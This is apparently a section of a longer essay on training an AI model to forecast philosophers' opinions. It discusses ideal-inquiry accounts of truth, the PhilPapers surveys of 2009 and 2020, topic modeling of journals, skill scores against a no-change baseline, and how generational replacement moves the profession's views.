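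Wright's weaker principle handles this problem better because it requires only that someone, somewhere, could have been well placed to judge, such as a witness standing in the house. This preserves the link between truth and possible evidence, but it won't help a developer who has to score an answer in 2050.

Probably little of philosophy depends on lost evidence, since the arguments about compatibilism, for example, will be as available in 2100 as they are now. Cases where the evidence may never exist for anyone are more worrying. If an insect's feelings made no difference to anything an outside observer could detect, inquiry could go on forever and either reach no agreement or agree on a mistake. By Wright's own account, truth can't consist in superassertibility in this sort of area.

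### Which conditions count as ideal?

Putnam denied that any one set of conditions is ideal for every question. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, it is best to be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and an unconfused mind. Those conditions don't help answer whether we have free will. Sometimes the best conditions for answering one question make it impossible to answer another.

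Wright adds that the description of the conditions has to build on our ordinary understanding of good judgement. If "ideal" only means "whatever it takes to get the right answer", then ideal inquirers get the right answer by definition, and a forecaster learns nothing from the description.

This demand is hard to meet in philosophy. In animal ethics, for example, one philosopher will want an ideal inquirer who has set aside any affection for particular animals, while another will think that a person without such affection can't see what matters. Each is likely to find that their ideal inquirer agrees with them. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, where different ways of extending our existing moral practices might give different answers.

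Yudkowsky's proposal partly leaves the choice to the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, but some initial procedure still has to work out what they would choose. He also admits that the same person can develop in different ways. In his example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. If Fred spent years learning enough to build one, the AI he built would probably depend on how those years went.

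Ideal inquiry may lead to several different agreements, or to none. Someone who defines truth by such agreement has to explain what to say about a claim's truth when there is none, and Wright thinks they should give up the assumption that every claim is either true or false. A forecaster should at least be allowed to answer that a question will never be settled.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

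A compromise is to forecast what philosophers will believe *if* their discussion goes well, for example after fifty more years of free and well-funded debate. This is more ambitious than predicting opinion under whatever conditions turn up, and it has a date on which somebody could check. To make it scoreable, the developer has to say what "free" and "well-funded" mean. An invented version:

> Suppose that from 2027 to 2076 the 100 departments on the list never employ fewer permanent staff than in 2026, and no government prosecutes any of those staff for their published work. Will at least 70 percent of the permanent staff say in 2076 that insects have moral standing?

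The developer applies the Brier score if the condition holds and cancels the question if it fails. The forecaster still does best by reporting the true probability of the majority given the condition, because a cancelled question adds no penalty, whatever the forecast was.

But a single recession in 2041 would cancel the question, as would a single prosecution. Suppose that if the condition has held so far, it has a 70 percent chance of holding through the next decade. The chance that it holds for all five decades is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Adding questions with the same condition doesn't help, because they will all resolve or all be cancelled. The developer can loosen the condition, and the table shows how quickly this helps.

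| Chance of surviving each decade | Chance of resolving in 2076 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

A condition loose enough to reach the bottom row would allow most of the things that distort opinion, such as modest cuts and quiet pressure, so the question would be nearly the same as an ordinary forecast for 2076.

The questions that do resolve have a subtler problem, because an accurate forecast can mostly reflect what sort of society protects its philosophers, and much less what free debate does to opinion. Suppose half of all possible futures are open-minded ones, where the condition holds 30 percent of the time and free debate would produce a majority for insects 60 percent of the time. In the other half, those figures are 4 percent and 10 percent. The condition then holds in 17 percent of all futures, nearly all of them open-minded, and the correct conditional forecast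 is 54 percent. But if free debate were guaranteed in every future, the majority would form in only 35 percent of them.

### Evidence available sooner

The training target has to be actual opinion at a stated date, because someone has to record the outcome that determines the reward. The agreement ideal inquiry would reach is still useful for choosing which opinion to record. For example, it is a reason to survey people who have studied a question closely as well as the whole profession. It is also a reason to look for earlier evidence of where better inquiry would lead.

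Deliberation experiments are one source of training data. In deliberative polls, political scientists survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. An organiser could do this with philosophers. A random half of 200 volunteers would spend a month studying the best available work about insects, and the model would forecast how their answers would differ from those of the other half. The result would arrive within months. An organiser who ran four rounds of 50 questions a year could collect 5,120 results, the size of Turtel and colleagues' training set, in about 26 years. That is still slow, but much faster than a thousand years.

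In Yudkowsky's terms, such an experiment measures a short distance. The volunteers can absorb existing arguments, but they can't learn from neuroscience that nobody has done yet, and whoever writes the briefing could bias them. With only 100 people in each group, chance alone would also often produce a gap of six or seven percentage points.

The experiments could also measure how much the groups' conclusions vary. If ten groups study the same material separately and end up with ten different distributions of views, there is probably no single end-of-inquiry agreement to find, and a model that confidently predicts one should lose points. The organiser could later check whether the groups' views moved in the same direction as the whole profession's over the following decade. If they usually did, that would be some reason to think a month of concentrated study predicts later opinion.

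Research communities that reach the same view without contact provide a different kind of evidence, closer to Peirce's example of light. Suppose two communities choose between two answers, and each has a 70 percent chance of choosing the one that ideal inquiry would reach. If they are independent, both choose it 49 percent of the time and both miss it 9 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84 percent of the time. If they instead share an opinion half the time because both learned it from the same source, and are independent otherwise, they are right only 75 percent of the time when they agree.

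The calculation depends on the 70 percent figure, which nobody can measure for a philosophical question. If each community had a 40 percent chance of being right, their agreement would lower the chance that the answer is right to 31 percent. Independence is also hard to establish. Philosophers in ancient Greece and ancient India both proposed that matter consists of indivisible particles, and scholars have disagreed about whether ideas travelled between them. Even without contact, the two groups might have made the same mistakes because they all had human brains.

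This wouldn't matter in the end on the picture of convergence that Putnam rejected. *Truth and Reality* notes that the fated agreement might include extraterrestrials and robots as well as humans. Current language models are bad candidates if a developer wants to use several AI models as isolated communities, because they learn from much the same text, including much the same philosophy. If five of them agree about insects, that could easily amount to only one independent opinion.

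## How is change in philosophical opinion measured?

The closest thing to a record of how philosophers' opinions change is a pair of surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. For earlier decades, researchers have only what philosophers published, which they can count in several ways.

### The PhilPapers Surveys

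Because it is hard to identify all the world's professional philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers invited all regular faculty at 99 leading departments to take the first survey, as they explain in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). Of these departments, 62 were in the United States, 18 in the United Kingdom and only 7 in continental Europe. Of the 1,972 people invited, 931 (47.2 percent) completed the survey.

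Each of the 30 questions was a short label with a few possible answers, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Physicalism is roughly the view that the mind is entirely physical. Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and the published percentages combine the two. They could also choose from nine other responses, including "accept both", "undecided" and "no fact of the matter". In a parallel survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results.

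For 2020 they kept the 30 questions and added 70. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of the other 60. They also widened the group to 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed the survey. Some of the main results were:

- On free will, 59 percent accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19 percent thought people have a free will that is incompatible with determinism, and 11 percent thought there is no free will.
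- 67 percent were atheists and 19 percent theists.
- 62 percent were moral realists, who think there are moral facts, and 26 percent anti-realists.
- 52 percent were physicalists about the mind and 32 percent were not.
- 34.5 percent thought some flies are conscious and 38.4 percent rejected this.

The last result is the closest real figure to the invented question about insects, though whether an animal is conscious is a different question from whether it has moral standing. Bourget and Chalmers first asked the question behind this result in 2020, so there is no trend yet.

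Bourget and Chalmers don't offer any of these figures as evidence of who is right. In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, they call the votes "a poor guide to philosophical truth". A developer who trains a model to predict the votes is relying on them for more than Bourget and Chalmers claim they show.

### Eleven years of change

Bourget and Chalmers measured change by comparing the 2009 survey results with those from 100 similar departments in 2020, where 648 of 2,407 people replied. They assigned respondents who chose a single answer to that answer and everyone else, including people who skipped the question, to "other". They also separately compared the responses of people who took both surveys.

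| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Some knowledge is independent of experience | 71.1% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| Classical logic | 51.6% | 39.8% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Switch the trolley | 68.2% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 67.4% |

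Half of the 67 answers in the comparison of departments moved by 1.8 percentage points or less in eleven years, and only seven moved by more than five. Even if the people who replied were a random sample of their departments, chance could easily move an answer near 50 percent by four points. So for most questions we can't tell whether opinion changed at all.

The people who took both surveys form a small panel, a group that researchers question repeatedly. Support for most answers in the panel also shifted by less than two points. This fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, but these are net figures, in which switches in opposite directions cancel out. For example, one question asks whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves (internalism) or only with the help of some further desire (externalism). In the panel, each answer had 34.7 percent support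 in 2009 and 32.6 percent in 2020. Perhaps hardly anyone changed sides, or perhaps many did in both directions. To find out, we would need to count the individuals who switched.

Opinion in the panel and at the departments sometimes moved in opposite directions. At the departments, the view that aesthetic value is subjective rose from 34.5 to 38.1 percent, overtaking the view that it is objective. In the panel, the subjective view fell from 39.8 to 36.2 percent, which left the two views tied. The rise in belief in knowledge independent of experience also came from people outside the panel. Views that gained more at the departments than in the panel were often those younger philosophers favour. This suggests generational replacement, a change in a group's average opinion because members leave and others join. A model that forecasts only how current philosophers' views will change would not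 account for this.

### The change that a form can cause

The largest change in the departments was an 11.8-point fall in support for classical logic, the standard system in which, for example, every statement is either true or false. Support for rival logics rose only 1.6 points. Most of the fall was matched by a rise in "other" answers, from 33.0 to 43.2 percent.

All seven changes of more than five points were falls, and in six of them the share answering "other" grew by between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Philosophers may have become less willing to pick a side, but the 2020 form also made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and anyone who did so counted as "other". In the full 2020 survey, 76 people accepted or leaned toward both classical and non-classical logic.

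"Other" also covers people with little in common, such as someone who has never studied the question and someone who has studied it for decades and thinks it has no correct answer. Bourget and Chalmers say that they chose an "other" option themselves on the logic question.

To correct for a general drift into "other", PhilPeople, the site that hosts the 2020 results, reports a "swing" for each answer. The swing is the change in the gap between the answer's share and the average share of all the listed answers to that question. In 2009, classical and non-classical logic averaged 33.5 percent, so non-classical logic, at 15.4, was 18.1 points below the average. In 2020 it was only 11.4 points below, for a swing of +6.7. This makes non-classical logic one of the answers that gained most over the decade, although its share of respondents rose by only 1.6 points.

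With the squared penalty from the insect example, a forecaster in 2009 who predicted no change would have received a penalty of 0.0020 on free will and 0.0246 on logic. The best way to beat that forecaster on logic would have been to predict the rise in "other", and perhaps the new answer form, rather than a shift in the debate between logicians.

The order of the questions can also change the answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The 2020 survey added the footbridge problem, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Among philosophers who chose either to divert the trolley or not to, 77.5 percent of those who saw the footbridge problem first would divert it, compared with 89.2 percent of those who saw the trolley problem first.

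If half of the respondents saw the new footbridge question first, it would have lowered the overall share who would divert the trolley by about six points. In the panel, that share fell six points among those who picked an answer, from 92.3 to 86.3 percent. This was the largest swing in the panel, and the added question could account for nearly all of it.

Wording causes similar problems. Bourget and Chalmers kept the labels short because longer explanations would have favoured one side and needed explaining themselves. As a result, respondents may read "naturalism" in different ways, and the most common reading could change between two surveys while the label stays the same. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the answers offered in the 2020 survey often overlapped or left out real positions.

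### Who counts as a philosopher

The choice of whom to survey can affect the results more than eleven years of changing opinion. In 2020, 12.5 percent of respondents at the comparable departments were theists, compared with about 19 percent in the full survey. That gap is three times the fall in theism at those departments between 2009 and 2020.

Both surveys also lean heavily toward analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. Bourget and Chalmers say it was difficult to find questions from other traditions that enough respondents would know, and philosophers from those traditions often reported feeling alienated. A forecast of "what philosophers will believe" that is scored against these surveys therefore mostly predicts the views of English-speaking analytic philosophers.

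Some groups within that population reply more often than others. In 2020, specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the population, and women were 0.77 times as common. Bourget and Chalmers estimated the effect of this imbalance by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Few results changed by more than three percentage points, but the share who think contradictions can never be true fell from 54.2 to 44.8 percent.

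Asking only specialists, who presumably know the arguments best, would reverse the result on whether God exists, since 78 percent of philosophers of religion are theists, compared with only 17 percent of other philosophers. Specialists may have been persuaded by arguments that others haven't studied, or religious people may be more likely to specialise in philosophy of religion. The survey doesn't show why the groups differ, and developers have to decide in advance which group a forecasting question will count.

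In early 2025, PhilPapers still described the 2020 survey as its most recent, and no later one seems to have appeared since. If the next survey comes after another eleven-year gap, it will be in 2031.

### Counting words in journals

Journals provide a much longer record than surveys, and computers can now process far more articles than any person could read. Weatherson, in *A History of Philosophy Journals Using Topic Modeling*, describes a study of more than 32,000 philosophy articles published between 1876 and 2013. A topic model is a program that sorts texts by the words that tend to appear together in them. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, used one on twelve leading journals:

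1. For each article, the program receives a list of its words and how often each appears, without their order.
2. The researcher chooses the number of topics. Weatherson settled on 90 after trying several numbers.
3. The program finds 90 patterns of words that tend to occur together and estimates the probability that each article belongs to each topic.
4. The researcher looks at the words and articles typical of each topic and gives it a name.
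5. For each year, the topic's share is the average of these probabilities, as *2 The Ninety Topics*, a chapter of Weatherson's online book, explains. If a year had three articles with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being about free will, the topic's share would be 40 percent.

One of the 90 topics is verification. The logical positivists, whose movement began in the 1920s, held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. By this verification principle, much of traditional metaphysics and theology is meaningless. Few philosophers accept the principle today.

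*4.5 Logic and Mathematics*, another of Weatherson's chapters, reports that verification peaked as a topic in 1950, at 4.5 percent of all articles, compared with an average of 1.5 percent over the whole period. According to Weatherson, verification became a topic of its own when people began to suspect that no version of the verification principle was defensible. Many of the articles tried to repair the principle after the latest objection, and *2.15 Verification* reports that the discussion lasted until about 1980. A developer who took the share of articles as a measure of support would therefore mistake 1950 for the principle's high point.

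Citations measure how much attention a view gets, not how many philosophers accept it. Philosophers may cite a view most while they are refuting it, and they have little to write about a view that nearly everyone accepts. Most philosophers believe in an external world that doesn't depend on our minds, but they don't each need to publish an article saying so.

Discussion of an argument can also peak decades after it is first made. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the stuff people call "water" is a different chemical, to argue that the meaning of a word doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's head. Philosophers discussed it most in the 1990s. A developer using journals to resolve a ten-year forecast made in 1975 would have checked them before that peak.

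Weatherson was also surprised by how long idealism, roughly the view that reality is mental, remained prominent in the journals. It dominated them before the First World War and was still a large presence between the wars. Histories often date its decline in Britain to 1903, when G. E. Moore published "The Refutation of Idealism" and Bertrand Russell published *The Principles of Mathematics*. Cambiaso and Romeo (2021) note that idealists remained active well after that, and that proposed dates for the end of the movement range from 1903 to the 1940s. This makes backtesting difficult. A backtest scores a method on past events, giving it only what was known before them, and a forecast that idealism would decline by 1925 could count as right or wrong depending on the date the developer chose.

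Topic models also have technical limits. *1.9 Strengths and Weaknesses* explains that the program matches strings of letters without using their meaning. In Weatherson's model, one topic mixed free will with political freedom, so a developer using it to track the debate about compatibilism would also have counted articles about political freedom. The program also can't distinguish a new subject from a new style. When British philosophers began to write in plainer language in the 1950s, the model grouped many discussions of old subjects into a new topic.

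*Topic models do not model topics* warns that researchers tend to see meaningful patterns in a topic model's output even when there are none, and that checking the output requires other methods and human readers.

### Counting citations

Co-citation mapping uses reference lists instead of words. If many articles cite the same two works, those works probably belong to the same discussion. A program counts how often each pair is cited together and adjusts for how often each work is cited overall. It then draws a map that places works often cited together close to each other.

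Suppose that 60 articles cite a famous defence of compatibilism, 50 cite a famous attack on it, and 40 cite both (invented numbers). A common measure of how close the two are is

40 / √(60 × 50) = 0.73

on a scale where 0 means that no article cites both and 1 means that every article citing one also cites the other. The defence and the attack would be neighbours on the map, because anyone writing about compatibilism has to discuss both.

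A researcher who maps the citations for each decade can see a debate form, split up or die out. That could help a developer identify which questions philosophers are still debating. But the map would stay the same if every philosopher in the debate changed sides and kept citing the same works.

### Reading for the position

Reading each article and recording which side it takes measures assent more directly. People can only do this for small samples, but a language model can do it for thousands of articles. The developer would ask the model whether each article on free will defends compatibilism, attacks it or does neither. Human readers would label some of the same articles to check how often the model is wrong.

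Even a fairly accurate model will distort the trend. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the articles that defend compatibilism but also mislabels 10 percent of the others as defences. If the true share of defences rises from 30 to 40 percent, the measured share rises from 34 to 42:

- Before: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34
- After: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42

A developer who knows the two error rates can correct for them. Correction is harder if the rates change over time, for example because the model understands recent prose better than prose from the 1950s. If the model wrongly labels 15 percent of the articles that don't endorse a view as endorsing it in one decade, and 10 percent in another, the measured share will differ by 3.5 points even when the true share is 30 percent in both and the other error rate is constant. That is about twice the typical change in the surveys over eleven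 years.

Even a perfect classifier would measure only what philosophers publish, which may differ from what they believe. Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers accept compatibilism and write one article each on free will, while the 40 who reject it write two each because they have more to object to. Only 60 of the 140 articles, or 43 percent, would defend the majority view.

The surveys could help calibrate this method. In 2020, respondents could agree to have their answers eventually made public. A developer could compare those answers with the model's estimates of the same people's views, based on their articles, to estimate how the views philosophers publish differ from the views they hold. This would only cover philosophers who agreed, but the resulting correction might make older journals more useful.

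### What a resolution source would need

Journals can show what philosophers were arguing about in 1950, but the outcome of a forecast about belief should come from asking people what they believe. The 2009 and 2020 surveys are a good start, and most of their problems are avoidable in a new series. Its organisers would need to

- repeat it every year or two, so that a single odd result doesn't look like a trend;
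- fix the wording, the answer options and the population, as in the insect example;
- keep the questions in the same order, and test any new one on a random part of the sample first;
- question the same people each time and add newcomers as they join the profession;
- publish how many people switched between each pair of answers, as well as the totals.

The panel also needs far fewer respondents. To measure a change in an answer near 50 percent to within two points, the organisers would need about 4,800 people per survey if they drew a new random sample from a large profession each time. Only 1,785 people completed the 2020 survey. With a panel, the uncertainty depends mainly on how many people change their answer. If 10 percent do so between surveys, about half in each direction, a panel of about 960 is enough. Newcomers to the profession need a separate sample, because the panel can't show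 generational replacement.

Measures of opinion change should also record how strongly people hold their views. If everyone who leaned toward compatibilism came to accept it outright, the published percentages wouldn't change, because they combine the two answers. PhilPeople's alternative scoring gives 100 points for accepting an answer, 75 for leaning toward it, 50 for a neutral response, 25 for leaning toward a rival and 0 for rejecting it. Compatibilism's average score would rise, so a model could get feedback on shifts in strength of opinion even when nobody had changed sides.

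None of this can be done retroactively, so a developer who wants to backtest forecasts against philosophers' reported beliefs has only one interval, from 2009 to 2020, and about 30 questions.

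## Does philosophical opinion settle enough to be forecast?

The small shifts between 2009 and 2020 don't rule out large ones over a century. But David Chalmers, who ran the surveys with Bourget, finds the longer record disappointing too. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he accepts that philosophy makes some progress but argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists have.

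### Chalmers's case

Chalmers defines his terms so that somebody could, in principle, check the claim. The big questions at a given time are those that philosophers of that time would call big, such as whether God exists. Convergence is a rise in agreement over some period. He measures it on the questions that were big at the *start* of the period, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they agree on the answer. Convergence is large if it matches that in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same years. His argument has two premises:

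1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If so, philosophers have not converged on *true* answers as much as scientists have.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers had converged weakly on truths, which Chalmers finds implausible. The first premise matters more to a forecaster, because a model has nothing to learn from opinion that doesn't change.

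To support the first premise, he points out that in 2009 the leading answer had less than 60 percent support on 23 of the 30 survey questions. He also compares the 23 open problems that David Hilbert published in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven. Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of Russell's and come close on almost none. Chalmers concedes that this evidence is partial, since nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909.

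He does see some convergence, mainly toward atheism. On the optimistic assumption that such shifts are toward the truth, he guesses that the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 was 10 to 20 percent higher in 2009 than in 1809. If he means percentage points, and the change was steady, the share rose by half a point to one point per decade. A survey of several hundred people can't reliably detect a change that small.

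Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers can usually deny a premise. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and scientists start from observations, but an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion almost always includes a step that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, some philosophers argue that consciousness isn't physical because we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without any inner experience. A physicalist can reply that zombies are conceivable but impossible, which was the most popular answer in 2009, at 36 percent. The argument has made the physicalist's view more sophisticated, but a survey with only the options "physicalism" and "non-physicalism" would not record that change.

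### What philosophers have settled

Philosophers agree much more about what is false than about what is true. Chalmers ran an informal internet survey asking for arguments that nearly all philosophers think establish their conclusions, and the great majority of the suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view.

The standard example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that reads three o'clock but stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief that it is three o'clock is justified and true. Most philosophers would say you still don't know the time, so the theory is wrong.

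Nobody in 1962 could have forecast the effect of Gettier's 1963 paper without expecting a counterexample like his to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. But a reader in 1964 could have asked how much philosophers would have to give up to deny that such cases refute the theory, and predicted that few would do so. A developer wants to train an AI to make judgements close to this one.

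Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems too. Descartes thought that matter was simply extension in space, and argued that thought could not be a product of extension. Later philosophers and scientists decided that matter is something that *fills* space, so his argument no longer shows that thought can't be material. Stoljar analyses Hume's problem of induction as a conflict between three claims:

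- A reasonable belief about matters of fact either comes from perception or follows with certainty from what we perceive.
- Beliefs about the future do neither.
- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable.

Stoljar says that philosophers now almost universally reject the certainty requirement in the first claim, which removes Hume's reason for thinking induction is irrational. He adds that this progress should not be dismissed as merely negative, because the only way to resolve a conflict between three claims is to give one up.

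Stoljar argues that philosophy makes progress even though philosophers still argue about minds and induction. He thinks they are now arguing about successor problems, which arise once earlier problems are solved. Similarly, a historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though we can go on to ask what caused the First.

This is a reasonable defence of philosophy, but it helps forecasters less. If a forecaster in 1641 had asked whether philosophers would ever agree that the mind is physical, the question would still be open. Whether philosophers would go on thinking that matter is extension turned out to have a clear answer, but to ask about it, the forecaster would have had to spot the weak assumption in advance. A model scored on a fixed list of questions isn't rewarded for spotting weak assumptions.

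Other questions leave philosophy. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of it, and many philosophers think that a question stops counting as philosophical once people have a reliable method for answering it. Chalmers partly agrees, but notes that psychologists haven't settled how the mind relates to the body.

For a backtest, the developer therefore has to take questions from lists written at the start of the period, as Chalmers does. A list of what philosophers argue about today contains only questions that have not settled, so a model tested on it would learn to predict that questions never settle.

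### Progress without agreement

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, argue that progress doesn't require agreement. If a field counted as having an answer only when 80 percent of its experts accepted it, a rise from 75 to 85 percent would be progress but a rise from 65 to 75 percent wouldn't, although equally many experts changed their minds. They suggest that progress could instead be measured by how close the experts' answers are to the truth on average. By that measure, a field that unanimously accepts a false theory progresses if half its experts move to a better one, even though they are now evenly split.

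This is another reason to forecast the whole distribution of views. But Dellsén and his co-authors also concede that disagreement often makes it impossible to tell which changes are progress. If expert opinion goes from unanimity to an even split, a developer can't tell from the numbers whether the half who changed their minds improved their views or made them worse.

On a related account, philosophical progress doesn't require any change in opinion. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues argue in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to understand more, usually because someone makes a theory, argument or distinction publicly available. A philosopher could publish the correct theory of morality, persuade no one, and still have made progress. If this is right, philosophy could make a lot of progress without producing a consensus to forecast.

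In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 paper for the Aristotelian Society, Lewis Ross observes that most publications seem to increase disagreement, and proposes that we look for progress in small research communities instead of in philosophy as a whole. A developer could likewise forecast opinion within these communities. For example, the question could be whether philosophers who think that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong will conclude that the *actual* or the *expected* consequences matter. Members of such a community share many premises, so someone who opposes an argument has fewer premises to deny.

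However, agreement within a community can rise because dissenters leave. If 60 of 100 members accept a claim and 20 of the 40 who reject it leave, support rises to 75 percent without anyone changing their mind. The developer would need to keep surveying the people who leave. Communities with incompatible assumptions could also each agree on an answer that contradicts the other's, and at most one of two incompatible answers is true.

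### Measuring skill against no change

A skill score measures how far a model beats the no-change baseline:

skill = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ baseline's squared error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose that the developer tests a model on four answers, one from each of four questions, with changes in percentage points (invented numbers):

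| Answer | Actual change | Model's prediction | Model's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | +3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | +10 | +6 | 16 | 100 |
| Total | | | 30 | 114 |

The skill is 1 − 30/114, or 0.74, and all of it comes from answer D. Without D, both errors are 14 and the skill is 0.

Luck could easily produce the same score. A model could pick one of the four answers at random and predict a six-point rise for it and no change for the others. It would score 0.74 a quarter of the time, and otherwise 0, −0.11 or −0.42. So the developer should recalculate the score with each question left out, and be suspicious if most of it comes from one question.

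The real surveys would probably have this problem, since support for most answers barely changed and support for a few changed a lot. Dellsén and colleagues note that among people who took both surveys, the largest gain for an answer already in the lead was 2.1 points.

Sampling error also limits how much skill is possible. Suppose true opinion on every question moves by two points, and the error in measuring each change has a standard deviation of two points. The baseline's average squared error is then 2² + 2² = 8. A model that predicted every true change exactly would still have an average squared error of 4, so its skill would be 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. With true changes of one point, the upper end of the rate implied by Chalmers's guess, the best possible skill is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

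### Forecasting the profession

Questions about the philosophy profession, as opposed to its doctrines, might seem easier. In October 2015 the author of Daily Nous, a news blog for philosophers, made five predictions about the next ten years, which he later graded in Daily Nous' *My Crystal Ball*:

| Prediction | His verdict |
|---|---|
| More students will major in philosophy | False |
| Philosophy will have a larger presence in business | Mixed |
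| "Women in philosophy" will no longer be newsworthy | Mixed |
| More collaboration with fields outside the liberal arts | True |
| A larger share of philosophers will be theists, which could split the discipline | False on both counts |

(The last prediction had two other parts. He gave himself no credit for one and couldn't grade the other.)

His prediction about majors would have come true with a six-year horizon, since the number of American philosophy graduates rose every year from 2016 through 2021 and began to fall in 2022. He had expected economic growth to make students more relaxed about their careers, and hadn't foreseen Donald Trump's election or the pandemic.

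Two of the others were too vague to grade cleanly, and he was only fairly sure about the one he marked true. The prediction about theists, the only one about what philosophers believe, did worse than the no-change baseline because the 2020 survey showed a slight swing toward atheism. That swing is an awkward test of the prediction, though, because it is measured from 2009 and so includes six years before he made it.

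This is one person grading a handful of his own guesses, so it is weak evidence of how predictable the profession is. Even with exact wording and a fixed data source, a model could learn to forecast enrolments very well without understanding any philosophical arguments.

### Which questions could carry a signal

Refutations are probably the most promising cases to forecast. A published counterexample to a specific theory can move opinion by tens of percentage points, far more than the sampling error. The developer should pose the forecasting question soon after publication, before philosophers' response is obvious, and survey the people who work on the topic.

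Narrow technical claims are similar. David Lewis produced a formal argument that the probability of a statement like "if it rains, the match is off" can't always equal the probability that the match is off given that it rains. Chalmers lists this argument among the few that changed what philosophers accept. Such a question may have only a few dozen specialists, so the developer could survey all of them, and the only sampling error would come from people who don't reply.

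Opinion can also shift quickly on new topics, because fewer people have already taken sides. Chalmers has the impression that he and Andy Clark persuaded more people that the mind can extend into things like notebooks than he persuaded to give up physicalism. He suspects that the idea itself won over as many people as the arguments did.

But on new topics the no-change baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose 20 percent say yes to a new question, 10 percent say no and 70 percent are undecided, and ten years later the figures are 40, 30 and 30. A forecaster might guess that the undecided share will fall to 40 percent and that those who make up their minds will split two to one, like the people who already have. That forecast of 40, 20 and 40 has a skill of 0.92 but requires no knowledge of the topic, so the developer should use this method as the baseline.

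A decade of survey results on long-running big questions, such as free will and the existence of God, would provide almost no signal, so a model that beat the no-change baseline might just have been lucky.

The developer would therefore have to train on small questions and hope that the skill transfers to big ones. Chalmers's explanation gives a reason to doubt this. Gettier's argument worked because almost nobody wanted to deny his premise, so a model trained on cases like his would learn to recognise premises that philosophers can't comfortably reject. Arguments about free will rarely have such premises, and the model would have had little training in weighing the premises they do have.

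## What moves expert opinion besides evidence and argument?

The philosophers who took both PhilPapers surveys changed their views little as a group. But a profession's opinion can shift a lot as new members replace old ones, even if nobody changes their mind. Who joins the profession depends partly on hiring committees, journal editors and the prestige of particular departments, and these influences may have little to do with which view is correct.

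### Change without anyone changing their mind

Imagine that 30 percent of philosophers retire over ten years and the same number of newcomers replace them. Of those who retire, 20 percent held a certain view, and 60 percent of the newcomers hold it. If everyone else keeps their opinion, support for the view rises by

0.30 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the largest change at the departments between 2009 and 2020.

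Usually some of the people who stay change their minds too. Researchers therefore split the total change into two parts:

change in support = s × (change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' support − leavers' support)

Here s is the share of the profession that stays, 0.70 in the example. The first part is conversion and the second is generational replacement. If support among those who stay falls from 40 to 30 percent, conversion subtracts 7 percentage points while replacement adds 12. Total support then rises by 5 points, even though established philosophers are moving away from the view.

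The formula assumes that the profession stays the same size, but growth gives newcomers more weight. If a profession of 1,000 loses 300 people and hires 1,300, newcomers make up 65 percent of it. With the original percentages and 40 percent support among those who stay, support rises from 34 to 53 percent.

The PhilPapers results allow a rough split between conversion and replacement, because the change in views among people who answered twice gives an estimate of conversion. The table assumes that 70 percent of the departments' staff stayed for the eleven years, and counts any change that conversion doesn't explain as replacement.

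| Answer | Total change (points) | Conversion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | +3.7 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| Some knowledge is independent of experience | +3.7 | −1.7 | +5.4 |
| Classical logic | −11.8 | −5.6 | −6.2 |

Chance alone could move any of these figures by several points, and people who answer two surveys may differ from those who answer one. So the table shows how the method works but is weak evidence of what happened.

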